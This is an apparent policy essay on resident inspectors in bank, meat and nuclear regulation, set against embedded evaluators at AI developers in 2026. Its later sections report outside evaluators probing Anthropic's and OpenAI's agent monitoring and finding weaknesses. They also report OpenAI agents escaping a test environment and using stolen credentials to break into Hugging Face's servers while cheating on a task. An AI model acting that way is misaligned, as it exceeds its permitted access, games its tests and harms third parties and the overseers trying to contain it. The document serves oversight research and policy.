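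The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana is the most obvious alternative explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, two states with little oil, and again found more risk-taking where supervision had collapsed. They also matched the thrifts with similar commercial banks, which had other supervisors, and found no comparable increase in risk-taking among commercial banks in the district. Together, these tests make the regional economy an unlikely explanation.

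The estimated cost is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the missing supervision. They measured the relationship between risky assets and failure at thrifts outside the district, then applied it to the extra risk inside the district. This gave a rise of five percentage points in the chance of failure. Twenty-four failures is about 5% of the district's almost 500 thrifts, but the main analysis covered only the 170 or so with federal charters.

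Before the move, supervisors visited these thrifts and examiners, who checked the books, worked from the regional bank's offices, so no thrift lost a resident inspector. The move cut the number of examinations per thrift by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. The study is therefore strong evidence that the amount of supervision matters, but it provides little evidence about where supervisors should be based.

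The end of the episode is awkward for supporters of permanent presence, because the district's thrifts stopped taking on extra risk when temporary staff with no personal knowledge of them arrived. At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts lent about 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and over 500 criminal referrals followed. Around 1986, the government also began to change how it organised thrift supervision, so the visiting staff may not deserve all the credit. Kandrac and Schlusche think supervisors who knew the thrifts might have achieved more, and that the gap may have narrowed in later years because the district's new permanent staff were getting to know them.

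### Banks whose supervisors moved away

Many regulators monitor firms through local offices, while a central agency holds the legal power over those firms. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. Compared with similar banks at the same time and place, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and lent more. The researchers conclude that the distance between supervisor and bank was one reason.

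Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found that banks lent more and took more risk after offices closed. The affected banks later had larger loan losses and failed more often in the 2008–09 financial crisis. Lim and colleagues think nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, restricted large payouts and given advice that improved returns for a given level of risk.

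These studies come closer to measuring the effect of presence than the Dallas one does, because the banks kept a functioning regulator and lost only the nearby office. But closing an office can change more than distance, since examiners who know the bank may leave and those who now have to travel may come less often. A regulator also chooses which offices to close, and may choose places where it already plans to supervise less. Comparing similar banks in the same place removes the effects of the local economy, but may not remove the effect of that choice.

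An examiner based in a nearby field office still only visits the bank. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the NRC's rejected option of basing inspectors near clusters of reactors. The field office closures suggest that a regulator loses something by moving examiners farther away, but they can't show whether it would gain by moving them from a local office into the bank.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, examines the effect of extra supervisory attention. The largest banks in each region get more supervision, so the study compares them with similar banks elsewhere that rank lower in their own regions. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns in their industry, yet were just as profitable and grew as fast. Some of the apparent benefit of residence could therefore come simply from the extra hours residents spend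 on one bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

More supervision also helps only if someone acts on what supervisors find. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank under the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, alongside a California state regulator.

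The Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review of its own part in the failure. According to its *Preface* (2023), staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks, with access to internal messages and the benefit of hindsight. Some interviewees had reason to blame policy rather than themselves, but the dates of the ratings and findings don't depend on anyone's memory.

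From 2021 a dedicated team monitored the bank continuously by meeting its managers and reading its internal reports, and also carried out detailed examinations. Supervision of this kind involves much more contact than an annual audit, but it doesn't require an office in the bank.

Until then, the bank had belonged to a group of regional banks that got less intensive supervision. Supervisors rated it satisfactory overall every year from 2017 to 2021 and rated its liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as strong. In 2018 the Board had raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed the bank's move to closer supervision by at least three years.

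The new team soon found serious faults, and in November 2021 it issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity. It also considered rating the bank's governance "Deficient-1", but the team, other San Francisco staff and Board staff decided they lacked enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They postponed the ratings until after an examination of governance, which in May 2022 found material weaknesses in the bank's board of directors, risk management and internal audit. The bank received the downgrade on 17 August.

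A "Deficient-1" rating normally leads to an enforcement agreement. The San Francisco supervisors, the Board's supervision and legal staff and the California regulator all worked on the draft agreement and waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

Senior officials had received warnings. On 1 December 2022 the team sent San Francisco's leaders and Board staff a memo that named liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their balances. If withdrawals forced the bank to sell its bonds, it would have to record the losses on them.

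At the time of the failure, 31 findings were still open, the oldest from June 2019. Going by their titles, 13 were about information technology and data security, and only one, from November 2022, was about how the bank modeled its exposure to interest rates. A bank can work through much of a list like that without addressing the risk that causes it to fail.

The review's *Executive Summary* attributes the delay partly to a preference for consensus and for gathering more evidence. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on information technology, then dropped it because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

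Detection failed too, since the supervisors never fully appreciated how dangerous it was for the bank to depend on such a concentrated group of depositors. An agreement signed in the autumn of 2022 might not have saved the bank, because rising interest rates had already reduced the value of its bonds. But the sequence of events makes it hard to argue that the supervisors needed more daily contact. They had known enough to demand changes for over a year, but the demand required agreement from people who were not at the bank.

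### Boar's Head: 69 breaches in a year

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, places inspectors in slaughterhouses and meat-processing plants. Inspectors must examine every carcass at a slaughterhouse and check a processing plant at least once per shift. At the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, which made ham, sausages and liverwurst, employees of the state's agriculture department did this work under an agreement with FSIS. They had the same training and duties as federal inspectors and recorded their findings in the same system.

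In 2024, liverwurst from the plant caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can grow at refrigerator temperatures. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 61 people in 19 states fell ill and ten died.

Inspectors had been recording dirty conditions at the Boar's Head plant for years. Nearly two years before the listeria outbreak, they warned of "major deficiencies" that could pose an "imminent threat" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Boar’s Head plant posed an ‘imminent threat’ years before listeria outbreak*, 2024). They had found rusted equipment, green mold on a wall and condensation dripping on the floor. Agri-Pulse counted 69 breaches in the year to 2 August 2024. Documents released later added to the record (Beach, *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, 2026).

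The inspectors could write up a breach and require the plant to restore sanitary conditions. FSIS could also suspend inspection, which stops production because a plant can't legally sell uninspected meat. But the federal reports cited in ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* listed no enforcement action against the company. Officials said the plant had taken corrective action when inspectors found problems.

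Escalation seems to have broken down here. The plant fixed each breach, so each record could be closed, and nobody treated the series as evidence that the plant's cleaning didn't work. FSIS concluded that inspectors should also consider whether repeated breaches add up to a wider failure, and that they need the training and tools to do so. An algorithm did produce a monthly list of plants with high breach rates, which helped FSIS's district offices decide where to look more closely, but FSIS now intends to revise the criteria.

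Federal specialists had also assessed the plant in depth in 2022. Marler, in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*, quotes the last paragraph of their assessment, in which they warned that the breaches could make products unsafe if the plant did not deal with them adequately, but concluded that no follow-up visit was necessary. Marler is a food-safety lawyer and a fierce critic of the agency, so his selection isn't neutral, but the quoted passage fits FSIS's later promise to have supervisors return in person after an assessment finds systemic problems.

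FSIS recommended the next in-depth assessment because of the outbreak investigation, which had opened on 12 July 2024, and the plant's recent inspection data. On 25 July, Maryland's health department found listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst, and FSIS suspended inspection of that production line the same day. Four days later, after tests had matched the bacteria to the outbreak and found listeria on a pallet jack that moved around the plant, FSIS suspended inspection of every line. It could act within hours once it had a laboratory result, but 69 breaches recorded in writing had not led it to act that quickly.

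The inspectors' records may not have identified the cause of the outbreak. FSIS says only that poor sanitation may have contributed. The company's food safety chief, Natalie Dyenson, blames problems specific to the liverwurst equipment and production, according to The Independent's *Boar’s Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people*. She has an interest in that explanation, but it could be right. Of the 81 samples FSIS took at the plant in July, only the one from the pallet jack tested positive. An inspector can see mold and meat residue every day and still not know where the listeria is. Stopping production earlier for a thorough cleaning would probably have reduced the danger, but it might not have prevented the deaths.

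FSIS has since told inspectors to check for specific listeria risks every week at all plants making ready-to-eat meat, and its field supervisors and district offices are supposed to look for patterns in the results. It also promised that an expert advisory committee would review its listeria policy. The USDA then dissolved the committee, and FSIS lost about 9% of its staff in the first half of 2025, according to Truthdig's *After USDA Cuts, Complaints Over Food Safety Spike*.

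Henderson (2025) reported in *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* that federal inspectors have replaced state inspectors at Jarratt. The Independent describes a rebuilt plant that reopened in early 2026, but also dozens of breaches at the company's plant in Petersburg, Virginia, in the second half of 2025. One inspector there noted that the same breach had occurred for the fifth time in a month, but recording the pattern had not yet ended it.

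### The argument that closeness breeds deference

Neither case seems to be simply one of inspectors becoming lenient. Captured inspectors would more likely have written up fewer problems, and those at Jarratt kept writing them up. Regulatory capture is still the standard objection to placing inspectors on site permanently.

The argument starts from inspectors' dependence on the firm's staff to explain the systems, supply the documents and answer questions. A resident inspector needs this help every day. This part of the argument is well supported. The supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on management's reports, and the Dutch studies of chemical plants suggested that inspectors learn less when the right engineer is away.

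The next premise is that daily contact leads inspectors to sympathise with the staff they depend on. They come to like the staff, share their view of what is reasonable, and may hope to work there. The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees some of the country's largest banks. In 2009 it commissioned an outside review of its supervision by David Beim and Christopher McCurdy. According to the Federal Reserve's later summary, the review found that supervisors were too averse to risk and too deferential, particularly when banks were making money, and that a culture of consensus delayed decisions and smoothed over complex issues. It also said that supervisors needed independent analysis to challenge the banks.

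The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, received similar advice. In 2013 a peer review it had commissioned questioned its practice of keeping examiners in the offices of large banks and warned of the risk to their objectivity. The reviewers, who included supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, were experienced and had no obvious reason to attack the OCC. But both reviews are expert judgements without a comparison group, so they can't show that examiners would have been tougher had they worked from their own building.

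Sympathy matters only if it also changes what the inspector does. Some studies have measured this, though they concern local ties more than residence. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. The same bank was almost twice as likely to get a downgrade from the federal supervisors as from the state ones. Differences between banks can't explain the gap, because the schedule decides whose turn it is. Kandrac and Schlusche note that banks also put off corrective action until the stricter supervisors arrived.

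That is good evidence that supervisors with local ties are more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the leniency mostly to state supervisors giving more weight to local economic conditions, and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors were hoping for jobs in the banks, so self-interest doesn't seem to have been the reason.

Supervisors can also be slow to act when they are not based at the firm. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures, mostly of small banks, which get periodic examinations rather than resident teams. According to the Federal Reserve, many examiners had identified the main risks but did not act in time to make managers reduce them. The same pattern appears in the 2009 review of New York, with its resident teams, and at Silicon Valley Bank. Being based at the firm may make the delay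 worse, but an agency that keeps all its inspectors at headquarters would probably still have the problem.

The last premise is that closeness makes examiners more deferential, and that this does more harm than their added knowledge does good. The field office closures count against this, because banks took more risk after them. If nearby supervisors had been badly captured, replacing them with distant ones should have made banks safer, or at least no riskier. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) concluded in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest. Their result applies to local offices, and the balance could be different for an examiner who spends every working day with the bank's staff.

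### What familiarity is worth

The main reply to the capture argument is that inspectors who don't know a site can't inspect it well. At Silicon Valley Bank, the large-bank team had to learn about the bank while its condition was deteriorating. Resident inspectors at reactors told GAO that they needed one to two years to learn a plant, although at Davis-Besse, knowing the plant for a long time did not help anyone find the cause of familiar symptoms.

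Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides of this argument. The Federal Reserve had supervised it as a regional bank for over 20 years when a new team took over and saw within months that risk management had not kept up with growth. Being new may have helped the team, but it also had more hours and stricter standards. Being new was also a disadvantage, because the team was contradicting colleagues who had just rated the bank satisfactory, and it didn't feel it had enough evidence to do so.

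To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a resident inspector notices 40% of serious problems in her first year at a site and more each year after, but becomes less willing to pursue the ones she notices.

| Year at the site | Notices a problem | Presses it if noticed | Notices and presses it | Average over a posting of this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% | 38% |
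| 2 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 56% | 49% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 78% | 50% | 39% | 47% |

A posting of three or four years works best here. Although the resident knows the site better than ever by the fifth year, she is only about as useful as a newcomer. If regular checks on her work kept her willingness to press problems at 90% from the second year onward, a five-year posting would average 59%, well above the best figure without checks, and a longer one would do better still.

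Checking inspectors' work protects their independence while keeping their knowledge of the site, which rotation throws away. How far this holds at a real site depends on how quickly inspectors become lenient, which is much harder to observe than how quickly they learn. If they hardly become more lenient, as GAO suspected of the NRC's resident inspectors, frequent rotation loses knowledge for little gain in independence.

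### Changing the auditor, the assignment and the pay

The most direct evidence on returning inspectors comes from factories that supply global brands. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which private auditors checked suppliers for problems such as dangerous working conditions and illegal labor. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of their team had audited the same factory before, and more when the team had more experience or training.

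The two results are compatible because general auditing experience is different from experience of one factory. A regulator can therefore move inspectors between sites without losing their general skill, but it loses their knowledge of each site. How much that loss matters depends on the site. An auditor can probably learn the layout of a garment factory in a day or two, but a reactor or a large bank takes longer to learn.

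A returning auditor may report fewer violations because the factory fixed what she pointed out last time, particularly if it knows what she looks for, rather than because she has become more lenient. Even then, there would be reason to send someone else occasionally, since the factory might have neglected everything she doesn't look for. The auditors also worked for private firms, made short visits and had no power to shut a factory, so the size of the effect may not apply to government resident inspectors.

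Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Suppliers may prefer auditors who report few violations, which gives audit firms that want more work a reason to report fewer. But suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that who paid caused the difference.

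An experiment in Gujarat tested this more rigorously. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for randomly selected plants over two years. This experiment is separate from the one in which the regulator's own inspectors made extra visits.

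The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers visited some plants unannounced soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particle emissions, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every plant they reported was a real violator, the auditors had passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some may have been made up.

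Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This response is unusual in research on inspection because it shows that more honest findings led to better conduct. It also required a regulator that would act on an honest report.

The experiment changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might achieve little if the plants still paid the auditors. Central payment alone would remove an auditor's reason to please the plant but give no reason to work hard, and an auditor could invent a reading to save the trip. The repeat measurements address both problems because they can reveal careless numbers as well as dishonest ones.

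For resident inspectors employed by a government, much of this reform is already in place. The government pays them, and the plant they inspect doesn't choose them. Private evaluators at AI developers are in a different position. A shortage of money can still weaken government inspection. FSIS aims to refund half of what states spend on meat inspection, but recently it hasn't had enough money to do so and has left the states to absorb rising costs. This gives a state a reason to spend less time in a plant, though no reason to favor it.

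Resident inspectors' work can less often be checked by repeating a measurement. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a second probe in the same chimney within weeks and compare the readings. It is harder to check a bank examiner's opinion of a board of directors, or a resident's decision that an odd noise from a pump isn't worth reporting. A regulator could still have a second inspector examine a random sample of the records and equipment without seeing the resident's conclusions. Where the two disagreed, a third person could find out who was right. After many such checks, the regulator would learn whether its long-serving residents miss more than its new ones.

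## Evaluators inside AI developers: what has been tried and promised

Evaluators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. They quickly found weaknesses in how the companies monitor their own AI agents. But the companies had a large say in what the evaluators could examine, and most of the detailed findings stayed private.

### Testing from outside

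Most outside testing of AI models is done through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send requests to a model and read its replies. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers typically get a pre-release version of the model, sometimes without the usual safeguards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators give the model questions or scenarios to find out whether it has dangerous skills, such as hacking, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked for. The developer can then add safeguards or postpone the release. OpenAI also has subject specialists try its models on realistic tasks and asks outsiders to review how it measures risk.

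The results may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure people can learn much from them about a model outside the test's specific settings.

A tester who has only API access also can't see most of the company. She can discover that a model can break out of a sealed test environment, but not whether the developer's own environment would contain it, or whether anyone there reads the alarms. She doesn't see the training, which may have rewarded the model for cheating, or the meetings where managers decide whether to go ahead despite a warning. Developers also use their newest models to write code and run experiments before releasing them. METR published an argument in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release (listed in METR's *Updates*).

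Later that year METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For the first review, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's latest report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing. A review like this can show that a company's argument is weak, but the reviewer depends on the company for nearly all the evidence.

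### Three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to a summary by the website 4o4-ai, METR reported that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public received only a short post.

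METR and Redwood did something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, but did not disclose it until 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and lent them computers that never left the building. They too found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

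These are good results for three and six person-weeks of work, and they show that outsiders can find faults that a developer's own staff have missed. They are weaker evidence that the evaluators needed to be in the building, because nobody gave a second team the same access remotely. The number of faults is also a poor measure of how safe either company was. Skilled people who attack complicated software for three weeks will usually find something, and readers who can't see the private reports can't judge how serious the faults were.

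Advance notice probably did little to weaken these evaluators' findings. A drug manufacturer can forge a missing record before an inspector arrives, but an AI developer can't hide a software fault that it doesn't know about. The developer can still improve its system, however, and OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the researchers worked, so they assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and earlier.

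OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. They would need another invitation to do so, whereas a resident inspector at a reactor can look at a repair the following week.

### Six days after the Hugging Face break-in

That summer, OpenAI also let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of what a group of its AI agents had done. In July 2026, the agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They were looking for information they needed for a task. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the task as a cybersecurity test on which the agents were trying to cheat.

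The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the agents' transcripts and told OpenAI, but did not receive a more complete set until the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have had to work from an incomplete record. The gaps may not have been deliberate, because the incident produced an enormous amount of data and OpenAI's own staff may not have known what was missing. Evaluators who can stay longer or return are better protected against both concealment and confusion.

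Even with the extra days, the evaluators had no direct access to the model or the infrastructure data, so they still had to rely on OpenAI for some of their information.

METR published the investigation on 26 August, after OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

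They also admitted that some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report reflected a worry that developers might stop bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents. This pressure differs from the sympathy that people fear in resident inspectors, because an evaluator can feel it without liking anyone at the company. An AI developer can decline to invite METR back after a harsh report, whereas a reactor operator can't keep the NRC out.

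### The promises of September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down in improving their models' capabilities in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not other companies did the same, and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

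Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to employees. Anthropic conceded that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture will also work with other developers, and Anthropic with other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

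Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But "expect to invest" is not a binding promise, and the companies said the money was for building capacity in the field, so it may not all pay for people who inspect Anthropic.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists four voluntary safety measures. One is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep this promise by hiring a firm for one scheduled audit a year, with no one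 on site in between and nothing published. The accord covers more companies than the pledges by Amodei and Altman, but it commits them to much less.

Amodei has since written a second essay. According to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, the essay lists five things that AI legislation should include, along with further steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

### Which evaluators are independent

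On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. The letter also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. By October it had more than 200 signatures.

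Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A harsh report on Anthropic's models could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic also chose Accenture and pays it directly, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform there.

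Anthropic has partly accepted the point about money. It said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. Neither reply deals with the joint business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, sets a narrower test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting company as large as Accenture could pass that test and still have a commercial reason to please Anthropic.

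David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answered that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use.

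This answers a charge about money better than one about personal ties, which can influence people who aren't paid. METR's record on Anthropic is some reassurance, since it found the company's risk report inadequate in May and contradicted the company again in November. That doesn't prove that METR is as tough on Anthropic as it would be on a company where it had no personal ties. But after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood described a pressure that would apply to any evaluator that needs an invitation, and that pressure is better documented than any favoritism towards Anthropic.

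### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside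 safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denied ever leaking any.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went further than that.

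By either account, contact with outside evaluators seems to have played some part in the dismissals. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can't easily prove that they never leaked anything, so outsiders have little basis for judging who is right.

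Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make an embedded evaluator's work harder. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has measured how common this fear is. But employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the problem with a written rule on what staff may discuss, which would also make real leaks easier to identify.

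### Who controls the reports

While OpenAI was defending the dismissals, it and Anthropic were negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Accenture presumably counts as a new firm, in which case Anthropic can veto reports by an evaluator it also pays. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators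 could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies have real secrets to protect and fear that evaluators will carry them to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. But an inspected AI developer, unlike a reactor operator, does the redacting, and the facts it most wants to keep secret can be the ones that reveal the risk.

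METR's largest project inside a developer shows how much redaction can remove. For eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

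METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

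METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time METR had the right to disclose that, and to state whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was assessing. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters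 more when a company redacts more.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. In May, METR could say only that Anthropic had not made its case. With much more access, it could make its own estimate and compare that with Anthropic's public account. The two reviews covered different reports at different times, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is the best evidence so far that deeper access changes what an evaluator can find out.

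McCandlish said this work began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic had announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a METR team under the pledge. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR is separately investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems.

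These projects total about 37 person-weeks across both companies, less than one resident inspector at a reactor works in a year. That total excludes the Hugging Face investigation, which added six days of work by a small team.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting OpenAI and the assessors.

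| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
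| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

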